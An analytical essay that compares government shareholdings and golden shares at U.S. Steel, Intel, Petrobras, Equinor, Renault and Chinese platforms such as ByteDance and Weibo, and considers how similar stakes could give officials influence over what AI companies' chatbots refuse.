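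The charter requires consent from Donald Trump, whom it names, or Trump's designee while Trump is president, and from the two departments at any other time. Asked about this, the White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The charter's wording doesn't support that. In an interview in Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who formerly worked on foreign-investment reviews, said the arrangement was arguably for appearances' sake, since both departments work for the president anyway. Heifetz is probably right that the president would prevail in a dispute with the departments, but a president can decide in one conversation, without the officials and lawyers who normally leave a paper trail when a department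 decides.

The charter bars Trump from designating anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management (S&P Global, 2025). An AI company would presumably want the same protection against anyone with ties to a rival lab.

### How a threat kept Granite City running

At Granite City Works in southern Illinois, U.S. Steel idled one blast furnace in 2019 and the other in 2023, after which the plant only processed steel slabs from elsewhere. In early September 2025, less than three months after the Nippon deal closed, the company announced that it would stop processing slabs there too, probably in November. It promised the roughly 800 workers no layoffs or pay cuts, according to Associated Press' *US Steel to end steel production at Illinois plant but no layoffs* (2025).

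Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then called U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, to say that Trump would use the golden share. Lutnick called paying idle workers "nonsense", according to Paoli's *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (2025). On 19 September the company reversed course and announced that it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City indefinitely. It said it had "found a solution", which it didn't describe. Three days later the White House said in a statement that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*, 2025).

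Trump apparently never had to refuse consent in writing. The *Harvard Law Review* article says that using the veto saved 800 people from losing their jobs, but the White House claimed only that he had threatened to use it, and the company had promised to keep the workers.

It is less clear that the charter covered U.S. Steel's plan to stop processing steel at Granite City Works while keeping its workers on full pay. Until June 2027 the company may not "close, idle or sell" the mill without consent, and a mill that processes no steel sounds idle in ordinary English. However, the clause exempts any "Temporary Idling", a term that Article VI capitalizes but doesn't define. The company could have argued that the idling was temporary because it was keeping the workforce in order to restart the mill. Full pay also avoided a breach of the separate clause on pay cuts. The United Steelworkers union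 accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while U.S. Steel said it was in full compliance. The government probably had the better reading, but it didn't have to defend it in court. The president's tariffs protect U.S. Steel's market, so winning the argument could have cost the company more than running the plant.

The White House had an obvious interest in taking credit, and U.S. Steel declined to discuss its account. The local congresswoman also claimed some credit. But the company dropped its plan within about two weeks of announcing it, and Lutnick's message is the most plausible reason.

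The government's director seems to have played no part in the reversal, since Trump filled the seat two months later, on 20 November. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) appoints David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the Class G director and designates William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department, to exercise the veto. Both keep their roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies had announced an "independent" director, which in practice seems to mean independent of Nippon Steel. Shapiro is unlikely to side with the company against the department, because he would lose the seat if he lost his government job.

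In December 2025, U.S. Steel said it would restart one of Granite City's blast furnaces, citing customer demand. If demand was the reason, the September plan might have turned out to be a temporary idling.

The agreement also complicated the United Steelworkers' contract talks with U.S. Steel and a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a repost from Bloomberg Law. U.S. Steel couldn't credibly threaten to close a mill or cut base pay without the administration's approval. The company announced that its talks ended in November 2026 with a tentative four-year contract for about 11,200 workers.

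The *Harvard Law Review* article describes this kind of continuing negotiation as an advantage of golden shares over fixed rules, because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a decision. But everyone else may never learn what the company offered in return.

### Intel's passive shareholder

The government received a much larger stake in Intel than in U.S. Steel, but with far fewer rights. Under an agreement of 22 August 2025, the Commerce Department would pay Intel about $8.9 billion in grants it had already been promised and receive up to 433.3 million new shares in return. Intel put the stake at 9.9% and the average price at $20.47 a share. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), 274.6 million shares were due at closing, at $20.74 each. The other 158.7 million, at $20 each, would stay in escrow until Intel received payments under Secure Enclave, a government chip program.

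The government's stake in Intel is passive, with no board seat and no right to inside information. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board doesn't recommend. This makes Intel's directors harder to replace, and Intel warns other shareholders in its filing that their votes will count for less.

Commerce may vote its Intel shares as it likes on anything that would violate the agreement, make it materially harder for Intel to comply, or materially harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception is the broadest. At an AI lab, a similar exception would probably cover a shareholder proposal to stop selling models to the military, which is one of the few ways a shareholder vote could affect what a lab's models do.

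The agreement also discourages Intel from giving up control of its factories, though it gives the government no vote or veto over that decision. Intel issued warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years. Boardroom Alpha's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that Intel was selling new shares at $95 a year later. At that price, if Intel gave up control, the government could buy nearly $23 billion of stock for under $5 billion, at the other shareholders' expense.

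The government's promise about how it will vote its Intel shares doesn't stop officials from calling the company or pressuring it publicly. Two weeks before the agreement, when the government owned no Intel shares, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, but Tan kept his job. It is harder to tell whether officials have informally influenced Intel's decisions since the government became a shareholder, because the terms in the filing don't require either side to disclose informal contacts. Intel warned investors that the government has "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company. It also said that only the Commerce Department had made promises, and that enforcing a contract against the government is inherently uncertain.

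### What reserved matters would look like at an AI company

An AI company's charter could adapt many of the U.S. Steel clauses. The list below is hypothetical.

| Decision that needs consent | Closest clause at U.S. Steel | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the model specification | Amending the charter | Direct: keeps the present rules in place |
| Departing from officials' recommendations on what the model should refuse | Trade recommendations | Direct: lets officials write new rules |
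| Releasing a model that refuses too few of a fixed set of test requests | The 85% price floor | Direct, and measurable |
| Releasing any new model | None | Indirect, through bargaining |
| Withdrawing a model | Closing or idling a plant | Keeps the old model's refusals in service |
| Selling a model to a foreign customer | None | None, unless that customer gets a special version |
| Cutting the budget for safety research | Reducing promised investment | Slow and hard to predict |

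A veto over the specification would help a government keep existing rules. A government that wanted a new refusal would have to bargain for it when the company needed approval for other changes, which would happen often if the company revised its specification as frequently as OpenAI does. But the company could avoid the veto by leaving the specification alone and changing the model's behavior through the system prompt or a filter. To prevent this, the veto would have to cover any material change in what the model refuses, and whether such a change had occurred would be much easier to dispute than whether a steel mill was idle.

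The clause on recommendations would give officials the most direct control. If Commerce recommended that a chatbot decline questions about a military operation, the company would need consent to let it answer them. The steel charter's penalty would work badly here because, while a court can undo the sale of a mill, voiding a prompt change doesn't take back answers that users have already read.

A minimum test score is easier to defend. The charter could require a model to refuse, say, 99% of a fixed set of requests for help with biological weapons, and outside testers could check the result. The charter would also need to limit how many harmless biology questions the model refused, or the company could pass by having it refuse every biology question. If officials were free to add questions to the test set, they could use the same clause to keep the model silent about a scandal. Fixing the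 test's subjects in the charter and giving the clause an end date, like those for the steel plants, would reduce that risk.

A veto over model releases might affect refusals more than a veto over the specification, even though it doesn't cover refusals directly. U.S. Steel could afford to keep an unwanted mill running for a while. An AI lab that has to hold back its best model for six months may lose its lead, so its managers would be quicker to make the model's answers less cautious in exchange for the government's consent. After Granite City, they would not need to wait for the government to refuse in writing.

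A sale to a foreign customer mostly affects who gets the model. It would change what the model refuses only if officials required a modified version as a condition of their consent.

The U.S. Steel terms don't appear to burden any constitutional right, according to the *Harvard Law Review* article, but courts may strike down terms in such agreements that do. A veto over a model specification would invite a free speech challenge, while a veto over release dates that didn't mention content would be harder to challenge on that ground, even if officials used it to get the same changes to the specification.

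## State owners at Petrobras, Equinor and Renault

The American stakes in U.S. Steel and Intel are less than two years old, too recent to show how a government behaves as a shareholder over decades. Brazil's oil company Petrobras, Norway's oil company Equinor and the French carmaker Renault have had state shareholders for much longer. In all three, the state's influence comes mainly from ordinary voting shares rather than a golden share.

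### How Brazil held down fuel prices

Brazil's federal government owns just over half of Petrobras's voting shares, so it can elect most of the board, which appoints the chief executive. Petrobras has been legally free to set its own fuel prices since 2002. But under Dilma Rousseff, who became president in 2011, the company's managers needed the government's permission to raise prices. The finance minister, Guido Mantega, chaired the board. He was responsible for keeping inflation down, and higher fuel prices would have pushed it up.

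Petrobras imported part of Brazil's fuel at world prices and sold it at home for less. In May 2014 it estimated that its petrol was 15% below international prices and its diesel 13% below, according to an unnamed source in TB Petroleum's *Brazil said to reject Petrobras gasoline price requests*. Each percentage point cost the company about $500 million a year, so the gap cost it roughly $7 billion a year.

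The government turned down Petrobras's requests to raise fuel prices. Later in 2014 the chief executive, Maria das Graças Foster, told a board meeting the minimum increase the company needed. A source quoted by Hydrocarbon Processing said it was the first time that year she had done so. In November, shortly after Rousseff won re-election, the government allowed increases of 3% for petrol and 5% for diesel. By then crude oil had fallen 25% that year, which had already narrowed the gap between Brazilian and international fuel prices.

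Estimates of the fuel policy's total cost vary. An industry lobby group cited by Hydrocarbon Processing put it at 60 billion reais or more since 2011, about $24 billion. Citigroup estimated more than $31 billion over three years. Energy Voice reported over $44 billion in operating losses during Rousseff's first term, "mainly" from cheap fuel, so its figure includes some other losses. About $25–30 billion seems a reasonable estimate for the policy alone.

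The government could make Petrobras lose money just by withholding approval, without issuing an order that minority shareholders might have challenged in court. A government with a veto over model releases could withhold approval in the same way.

### The 2016 law and the dismissals that followed

In 2016, after a large corruption scandal at Petrobras, Brazil passed a law barring ministers, state and city secretaries, and political appointees in the administration from the boards and senior management of state-owned companies. Brasil de Fato reports that the law also bars anyone who has worked on an election campaign or helped run a political party in the previous 36 months. Under these rules, Mantega could not have chaired the Petrobras board.

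The law also covers public policy tasks that a private company wouldn't take on, such as selling fuel at a loss. The government must set out such a task in a law, regulation or contract, and the company must disclose what the task costs. Petrobras's bylaws also require the government to make up the difference.

The Communist Party of Brazil challenged the bars on politicians in the Supreme Court, and on 16 March 2023 Justice Ricardo Lewandowski suspended part of them. President Lula's government supported the challenge. According to Brasil de Fato, its lawyers called the law "inadequate and excessive" and argued that private-sector executives have conflicts of interest too. They do, but they don't also set fuel taxes, as the government does. In April 2023, the government used its votes to put the energy ministry's secretary for oil and gas on the board, and he became its chair. The full court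 upheld the bars in May 2024, according to the law firm BMA, but left appointments made during the suspension in place.

The 2016 law restricts who may be chief executive of Petrobras but not why the government may replace them, so it did not protect them from dismissal. President Jair Bolsonaro announced the removal of Roberto Castello Branco in February 2021, after a series of fuel price rises. His successor, Joaquim Silva e Luna, lost the job in 2022 after another large rise. The next chief executive, José Mauro Coelho, lasted about two months. In May 2024, within a week of the Supreme Court's ruling, Lula dismissed Jean Paul Prates after disputes over dividends and investment.

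However, Silva e Luna and Coelho both kept raising prices, even though Bolsonaro had removed their predecessors for doing so. The company's pricing policy, its bylaws and the directors' fear of lawsuits seem to have limited Bolsonaro's influence on prices for a while, although he could dismiss the chief executive. Petrobras dropped its formal link to import prices only in May 2023, under Prates.

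The law's approach to compensation faced a harder test in 2026, when war between the United States and Iran pushed oil above $116 a barrel. The government paid openly to keep fuel cheap, whereas under Rousseff the shareholders had borne this kind of cost and outsiders had to estimate it. Petronotícias' *Petrobrás recebe novos repasses de programas de subvenção aos combustíveis* (2026) reports that the company has received about 18 billion reais, or $3.5 billion, in subsidies on diesel, petrol and cooking gas. On 26 November the government extended a diesel subsidy of 2.12 reais a litre for another 30 days, at a cost of up to 10.5 billion reais, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Governo prorroga subsídio de R$ 2,12 ao diesel por mais 30 dias* (2026).

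The subsidies may not have covered Petrobras's full discount on diesel. Two days before the presidential runoff of 25 October, its diesel was 3.53 reais a litre below the world price. Jornal de Brasília's *Defasagem do diesel nas refinarias da Petrobras ultrapassa subvenção* (2026) reports that this gap exceeded the subsidy and that the market expected a price rise after the vote. Rizério's *Petrobras terá que reajustar diesel?* (2026) reports that banks still saw a wide gap three days after the vote.

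The chief executive, Magda Chambriard, gives a commercial explanation. She said Petrobras lost money and market share because it followed world prices closely in 2018 and 2019, in an interview quoted by Grandi (2026) in *Petrobras admite surpresa com escalada do petróleo e ainda não definiu reação*. She may be right, but a chief executive who privately disagreed would have good reason to say the same, given what happened to her predecessors. In June 2026, Lula denied that the government interferes in Petrobras but insisted on his right to discuss its role, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo não tem ingerência na Petrobras* (2026).

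It is also easy to see interference where there is none. In September, Petrobras announced a petrol price rise late one night and cancelled it four hours later. Mann (2026), in *Petrobras Announced a Fuel Price Rise and Cancelled It Four Hours Later*, attributes the reversal to a tax change, although it looked like the result of a call from the president's office.

### Norway's restraint at Equinor

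The Norwegian state has more voting power at Equinor than Brazil has at Petrobras. Norway owns 67% of Equinor, and every share carries one vote, according to Equinor's *Our shareholders*. A state-owned fund manager holds about 4% more. Norwegian law requires two thirds of the votes to change a company's articles of association, so the state could change Equinor's without any other shareholder's support.

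The Norwegian state limits its influence over Equinor mainly through procedure. Equinor explains that under principles the government set out in 2002, the year after the company's partial privatization, the state must treat all shareholders equally, be open about its ownership, and make its decisions as an owner at the general meeting. A minister who wants to overrule the board must therefore do so by a vote that other shareholders can see. Neither ministers nor serving officials who deal with the company sit on the board. An 18-member corporate assembly, rather than the state itself, elects the directors. Shareholders choose two thirds of the assembly, and employees choose the rest.

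The state also publishes its expectations of Equinor, including that the company operate in line with the goals of the Paris climate agreement. At the 2023 general meeting, the chair read out a formal statement from the ministry that holds the shares.

That ministry used to be the petroleum ministry, which also handled many of the oil industry's cases and complaints. It could therefore raise the value of the state's shares by ruling in Equinor's favor, and competitors had reason to suspect that it might. The government moved the shares to another department after a parliamentary committee asked it to consider a change, according to EnergyWatch's *Norwegian state relegates Equinor ownership*. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries has managed them since 2022. Different officials now handle the shares and the industry's cases, but both ministries still answer to the same cabinet.

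In 2025, the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a campaign group, and two Nordic institutions, Folksam and Sampension, put forward a shareholder proposal to make Equinor's climate plans more transparent. They wanted the board to explain how it assessed the inconsistency between its planned increase in oil and gas production and the state's own expectation on the Paris Agreement. The ministry had enough votes to pass the proposal alone. It voted against the proposal and backed the company's plan, although 19% of the votes from other shareholders were in favour, according to the campaign group's *Not stewardship but abdication*. In 2023, shareholders put forward seven proposals and the meeting adopted none of them, according to Equinor's *Minutes from the Annual General Meeting 2023* (2023).

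The campaigners regard this as a failure of ownership, and they have a point. An expectation does little if the owner won't ask the company how it plans to meet it. A less flattering explanation for the ministry's restraint is that Norway earns dividends and heavy taxes from Equinor's oil, so leaving the board alone was also profitable. The 2025 vote shows that a government with two thirds of the shares can decline to overrule managers despite public pressure to do so, though it would be stronger evidence if the government had had something to lose by declining.

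A state that treated an AI lab as Norway treats Equinor might publish an expectation that the lab's models treat political parties even-handedly, then let the board decide what that means for the model specification and refusals. The lab's engineers would have more freedom than under direct orders. But if the models were slanted, the state might do no more about it than Norway did about Equinor's production plans.

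### How France bought votes at Renault

France owned 15% of Renault at the start of 2015. The Florange law of 2014 gave two votes per share to investors who had held their shares in a listed company for at least two years, unless the company's shareholders opted out. The French state qualified. Renault's board wanted to keep one vote per share, partly to protect the company's alliance with the Japanese carmaker Nissan, and asked shareholders to opt out at the general meeting on 30 April.

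The opt-out needed two thirds of the votes, so the state could block it with slightly more than a third. With 15% of the shares, the state could be sure of blocking it alone only if less than 45% of all shares were voted. On 8 April the finance ministry announced that it was buying up to 14 million more shares, for between €814 million and €1.232 billion, which would raise the state's stake to as much as 19.73%, according to Reuters' *France raises Renault stake to ensure long-term control* (2015). With that stake, the state could block the opt-out alone at a turnout of up to about 59%, or at a higher turnout with a few allies.

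In a statement before the meeting, Renault (2015) said that the state's temporary purchase greatly reduced the chance of the opt-out passing. Just Auto's *Furious Renault weighs options at AGM setback* reports that the opt-out failed.

The state's original 15% stake in Renault gave it about 18% of the votes, because Nissan's 15% stake carried none. Double votes would have raised the state's share to 30% if no other shareholder had qualified for them. Other long-term investors also qualified, so the gain was smaller.

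All of these were ordinary shares. Unlike the special rights of a golden share, double votes were available to any investor who kept Renault shares for two years, according to DW's *France buys more Renault shares* (2015). Unusually, the same government that wrote the voting rule then spent around a billion euros to stop other shareholders from opting out of it. Global Finance's *Government ups its stake in Renault* reports that when the law passed, the economy ministry insisted double voting was not mandatory.

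Emmanuel Macron, then the economy minister, said the state didn't plan to keep the extra shares for long, and it sold them in 2017. In December 2015, after months of dispute, the state also made a concession to Renault and Nissan by agreeing to limit its votes on most ordinary matters to 17.9%, or 20% if turnout was unusually high. It kept its double votes for a list of major decisions.

A government's small stake in an AI company could grow in the same way. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, a government with 5% could buy more just before a close vote on directors. A contract that capped the government's total holding or votes would prevent this if the cap covered shares bought through brokers and other public bodies.

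### What the OECD recommends

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, publishes the main international standard for governments that own companies, the *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). The standard isn't binding, and the OECD says governments follow it to very different degrees.

It calls for a clear separation between the officials who manage the state's shares and those who regulate the market or make policy for it. The move of Equinor's shares to the trade ministry fits this advice. Brazil clearly went against it when its finance minister chaired Petrobras while fighting inflation. In the United States, the Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also licenses exports of advanced chips. For an AI lab, the advice would mean that the agency that tests models for danger should not own shares that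 gain value when a model is released.

The OECD recommends a transparent, merit-based process for choosing directors, with candidates' names published before the shareholders' meeting. Politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not be directors, and former ones should wait for a fixed period before joining the board. Civil servants may serve if they are qualified, but they shouldn't take part in regulatory decisions about the same company. Governments should remove directors only for good cause, and not because an election has changed who is in power. Petrobras would have had a more stable decade if Brazil had followed this last rule as well as the 2016 law.

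Under the advice on instructions, which is the most relevant to chatbots, the state should set broad goals and stay out of operational decisions. It should publish the kinds of decision on which it may give instructions, send its policy goals through the body that holds the shares rather than through individual directors, and keep accurate records of its communications with the company. The company should be able to report officials who overstep. If these rules applied to an AI lab, a minister who called privately about a system prompt would have to record the call or clearly breach them. A minister could still leave the call unrecorded, but an employee who learned of it could cite the rule and would have somewhere to report the breach.

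Whether the OECD guidelines would apply depends on how much control the government has. They cover companies where a government can appoint most of the board, so the Sanders bill would probably bring every large American AI company under them. A passive 5% stake in OpenAI would normally fall outside them. The OECD says that whether a golden share brings a company under the guidelines depends on how much power the share gives the state.

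### Do state stakes reliably lead to interference?

R Street, a think tank that opposes public stakes in AI companies, cites Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault to argue that governments with stakes in companies "consistently intervene" and that the size of the stake hardly matters. It describes France's purchase of Renault shares as a golden share leading to "direct, limitless political control". The shares were not a golden share, and the description exaggerates the control France gained. France won a vote about voting rights, but accepted a cap on its own votes within the year.

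Equinor is a counterexample to the word "reliably". The Norwegian state has held a large majority since the company listed in 2001 and had a popular reason to intervene in 2025, but it left the decision to the board. R Street could fairly answer that Norway has unusually strong institutions and that Equinor sells oil, whereas the think tank is mainly worried about new technology. But by making the first point, R Street would concede that interference depends on the rules and habits around the shares, not just on who owns them.

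R Street also cites OECD research as showing chronic underperformance and political interference at state-owned companies, and says the 2024 guidelines highlight these findings. The guidelines are more balanced, warning that state-owned companies may suffer from political meddling but also that an owner who is too passive can let managers serve their own interests. They take no position on whether a given activity should be done by the public or private sector.

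Statistical studies give R Street some support. *Politically Connected CEOs, Corporate Governance, and Post-IPO Performance of China's Newly Partially Privatized Firms* (Fan, Wong and Zhang, 2007) compared 790 Chinese companies after the state sold some of their shares to the public. About 27% had a chief executive who was a current or former government official. Over the three years after listing, those companies' stock returns were almost 18% worse than the others', and their chief executives were more likely to bring other officials onto the board. *Political Connections of Newly Privatized Firms* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2008) looked at directors in 245 privatized companies from 41 countries. The 87 companies with a current or former politician on the board had weaker accounting results than the rest.

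Neither result proves that the officials caused the poor performance. Governments may be more likely to keep officials on the boards of companies that are already weak or have costly public duties. The studies measured profits and share prices, which might not change if a director got a chatbot to avoid one awkward subject.

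## China's 1% shares and board seats in ByteDance and other platforms

The Chinese government has bought shares in private internet companies largely to influence what they publish, whereas the state shareholders of Petrobras, Equinor and Renault cared about fuel prices, dividends and voting rights. The government usually takes about 1% of a subsidiary and a seat on its board. These holdings, which Chinese officials call special management shares, are the closest precedent for a government-appointed director with a say over a chatbot's answers.

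### How a plan to shrink state ownership reached private platforms

The special management share began as a way to reduce state ownership. Under a reform agenda the Communist Party adopted in 2013, the state could give up its majority in a media company but keep a small holding with special rights. A state-owned publisher could then raise private money while the party kept control of the editors.

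By 2016, China's media regulator was advising state groups that took such shares, according to the NZ Herald. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) recounts that in May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, ordered online news services to adopt the system. Many of these services belonged to private companies, so a system for letting private money into state media became a way for the state to take shares in companies it had never owned.

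The state usually buys its shares in platforms through the China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2016, according to Yang and Goh (2021). The fund holds its shares through a small company, sometimes jointly with other state bodies. This company buys about 1% of a Chinese subsidiary that holds a platform's licenses, and it appoints one of the subsidiary's directors. A contract or the subsidiary's articles of association can give the company further rights.

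The same fund also makes ordinary investments. It had backed 100 companies by October 2026, and 36 of them had gone public, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a Chinese survey of state investment funds. An investment from the regulator's fund doesn't necessarily give the state any say over a company's content.

### ByteDance's third director

ByteDance owns TikTok, the Chinese video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. On 30 April 2021, one of its main Chinese subsidiaries, Beijing ByteDance Technology, sold a 1% stake to WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, a company owned by three state bodies. BusinessLive's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021) lists them as the internet regulator's fund, the national broadcaster China Media Group, and the Beijing city government's investment arm. NDTV more precisely identifies the second as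 a subsidiary of China National Radio and the third as the Beijing Cultural Investment Development Group.

The buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price valued the whole subsidiary at about $31 million, when investors valued the ByteDance group at well over $100 billion. Much of the group's value lay outside the subsidiary, but the price still looks nominal. The state presumably bought the shares for the rights that came with them rather than for a financial return.

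Those rights included appointing one of the subsidiary's three directors. The state chose Wu Shugang, an official from the internet regulator with a background in propaganda. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Wu could name the group's chief editor, who is in effect its head censor, and had a say in strategy, mergers and top executives' pay.

If that report is right, the power to choose the chief editor probably matters more than Wu's vote. The other two directors can outvote Wu on ordinary business, but a chief editor decides many questions about banned topics and doubtful videos that never reach a board. An editor who owes the job to the state's director also has little reason to wait for instructions. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be the person in charge of the model specification, or of the staff who score a model's answers in training.

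The state bought shares in a subsidiary, not in the parent company, where ByteDance's foreign investors hold theirs. The subsidiary holds some of the licenses for Douyin and Toutiao, and the deal gave the government no stake in TikTok, according to City A.M.'s *Beijing takes stakes in ByteDance and Weibo domestic entities*. A list of the parent's shareholders and directors would therefore include neither the 1% stake nor Wu. A government could do the same at an American AI company by taking a board seat at the subsidiary that runs the chatbot.

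### What Weibo tells its American investors

Weibo, a social network similar to X, is listed in New York and must describe its structure to US regulators, so its filings are better evidence than press reports about ByteDance. The state's 1% stake is in a company called Weimeng. Weimeng and Weibo own no shares in each other. According to Weibo's *Form 20-F* for 2025, four employees of Weibo or its parent company own the other 99% of Weimeng.

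This arrangement exists because Chinese law limits foreign ownership of internet businesses. The listed company, registered in the Cayman Islands, controls Weimeng through contracts, including one in which shareholders hand over their voting power. The contracts are with the individual shareholders, so they presumably don't bind the state's company. Weimeng, one similar company and their subsidiaries brought in 85.9% of Weibo's revenue in 2025, so a tiny stake in Weimeng put a state director close to most of the business.

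Yang and Goh report that WangTouTongDa, a state company belonging to the internet regulator's fund, invested in Weibo's affiliate Weimeng in April 2020. Weibo's annual report for 2025 describes WangTouTongDa as "a third-party minority stake holder" beneath the ownership chart and covers the investment in a separate section. WangTouTongDa can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors. Weibo has also disclosed that it can veto certain matters related to content decisions and some of Weimeng's future fundraising.

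The phrases "certain matters" and "content decisions" have no obvious limit. The veto might cover only changes to Weibo's general rules, or it might also cover a single decision to leave a topic open for discussion. Even the narrower veto would let the shareholder stop Weibo from relaxing a strict rule. To get a new rule, the shareholder would have to bargain, as would the holder of a veto over a model specification. The veto over fundraising would help, since a company that needs money quickly has a reason to agree to other requests.

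The percentage of a company that a government owns is a poor guide to its influence. The US government's passive stake in Intel is almost ten times as large as China's 1% stakes but carries far fewer rights.

### Alibaba and Tencent

Tech investors and corporate lawyers in China told Oster and Osawa, journalists at The Information, that they expected deals like ByteDance's at Tencent, Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou.

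On 4 January 2023, a company under the regulator's fund acquired 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology. Two people involved said the regulator wanted tighter control over content at Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser, UCWeb, according to the NZ Herald. The subsidiary also got a new director, Zhou Mo, who shares a name with a mid-level official at the regulator. The Financial Times reported the same month that a stake in a Tencent subsidiary was under discussion.

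The government's powers under many of these shares are unclear. The Alibaba case is good evidence of the regulator's purpose, but it doesn't show whether the director has a veto like the one at Weimeng, or whether anything on Youku changed.

### Does the ByteDance seat cover Doubao?

ByteDance also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Wu was appointed to the board of Beijing ByteDance Technology, which became Beijing Douyin Information Service in 2022. Doubao's terms of service have named a different company, Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology, as its operator. Wu's seat therefore doesn't automatically give the state a director at the company that Doubao's users contract with.

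The state's 1% stake and board seat in one ByteDance subsidiary might still give it influence over Doubao, which another subsidiary runs. If the chief editor's authority covers the whole group, as the Financial Times report suggests, it could include Doubao. A veto that belonged only to the 1% shareholder would be less likely to cover it. ByteDance could also apply Douyin's content rules to Doubao, whatever the articles of association require. It is unknown which of these is true, or whether a state director has ever commented on Doubao's training or refusals.

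### State money in DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers

State funds have also invested directly in Chinese AI developers, but these investments look different from special management shares. The main investor is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the industry and finance ministries started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion). By October 2026, it had disclosed direct investments in three developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling AI, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026).

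DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026. The state's chip fund did not lead the round, although some had expected it to. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes his investment as a way to keep steering the company.

The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, agree not to sell for five years, and give up voting rights. Only the national AI fund could invest in DeepSeek directly, keep its votes and avoid the ban on selling. Reuters reported these terms in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information, but couldn't immediately verify them. Company records from July support part of the account, showing the fund as a direct shareholder with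 0.28% and a partnership with 8.52%, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

The fund paid the market price for its 0.28% of DeepSeek, about 980 million yuan at a valuation of 350 billion yuan, whereas the state paid almost nothing for its 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary. The fund's votes can't decide anything while Liang controls DeepSeek. However, Chinese company law lets a direct shareholder inspect board resolutions and financial reports, which could show the fund some of the company's plans. Investors in the partnership don't get that right merely by joining it.

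DeepSeek raised more state money in its second round. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that 31 investors joined a second partnership in November, and that the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom contributed about 7.7% and 2.9% of its capital. If this partnership received all of DeepSeek's new shares, it owns about 17% of the company, which would give China Mobile an indirect interest of about 1.3% and China Telecom one of about 0.5%.

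China Mobile may therefore have a larger financial interest in DeepSeek than the national AI fund does, but a weaker formal say in its decisions. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages the second partnership. 杨 reports that investors who asked for better terms mostly heard that there was no room to negotiate, and that participants could get little information about DeepSeek. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules didn't allow it to join such a structure. At least in this deal, a popular private company could set conditions for state investors, although Liang would still have had to obey the laws of the state that owned them.

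Less is known about Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi chatbot. Caixin reports that the national fund joined a funding round that valued the company at $35 billion, while 战投观察 says the fund led it. Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reports that a vehicle of the national social security fund also became a shareholder in July. Neither investor's rights are public.

The stake in Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generating business, is about 1.14%, close to the usual size of a special management share. But the fund paid 1.4 billion yuan, which is not a typical price for such a share and implies a value of about 123 billion yuan for the business, so this also looks like a financial investment. It is unknown whether the stake includes any say over what Kling will or won't generate.

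The internet regulator's fund owns shares in at least six companies that 战投观察 classifies as large-model developers, including ModelBest and Shengshu. These holdings deserve more attention than their size suggests because the regulator also oversees chatbots. But the fund's record of taking companies public is also consistent with ordinary investing, and there is no public evidence that it has special content rights at these six companies.

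Zhipu and MiniMax, two other large developers, are both listed in Hong Kong. State-backed funds from Hangzhou and other cities invested in Zhipu in 2025. It is unknown whether any state shareholder has a special right over content at either company.

### Whether the shares changed what platforms published

Chinese platforms must obey censorship rules whether or not the state owns part of them. In April 2018, three years before Wu's appointment, regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly, and the company promised to expand its content-checking staff from 6,000 to 10,000. Weibo had been deleting political posts for about a decade when a state director joined its board.

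A count of deletions before and after a purchase would therefore be hard to interpret. Comparing platforms would be a slightly better test. From April 2020 to April 2021, Weibo's subsidiary had a state shareholder and ByteDance's did not, so researchers could check whether Weibo became stricter faster than Douyin did. But that was also the first year of the pandemic, which people discussed heavily on Weibo, and officials may have started with the platform that worried them most. Counting deletions would also miss any videos that Douyin left online but stopped recommending because of their subject.

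The regulator's goal at Alibaba and the veto at Weibo show that the state wanted influence over content and formally obtained some. They can't show how often the state used that influence, or whether it got anything that an ordinary regulatory order would not have achieved.

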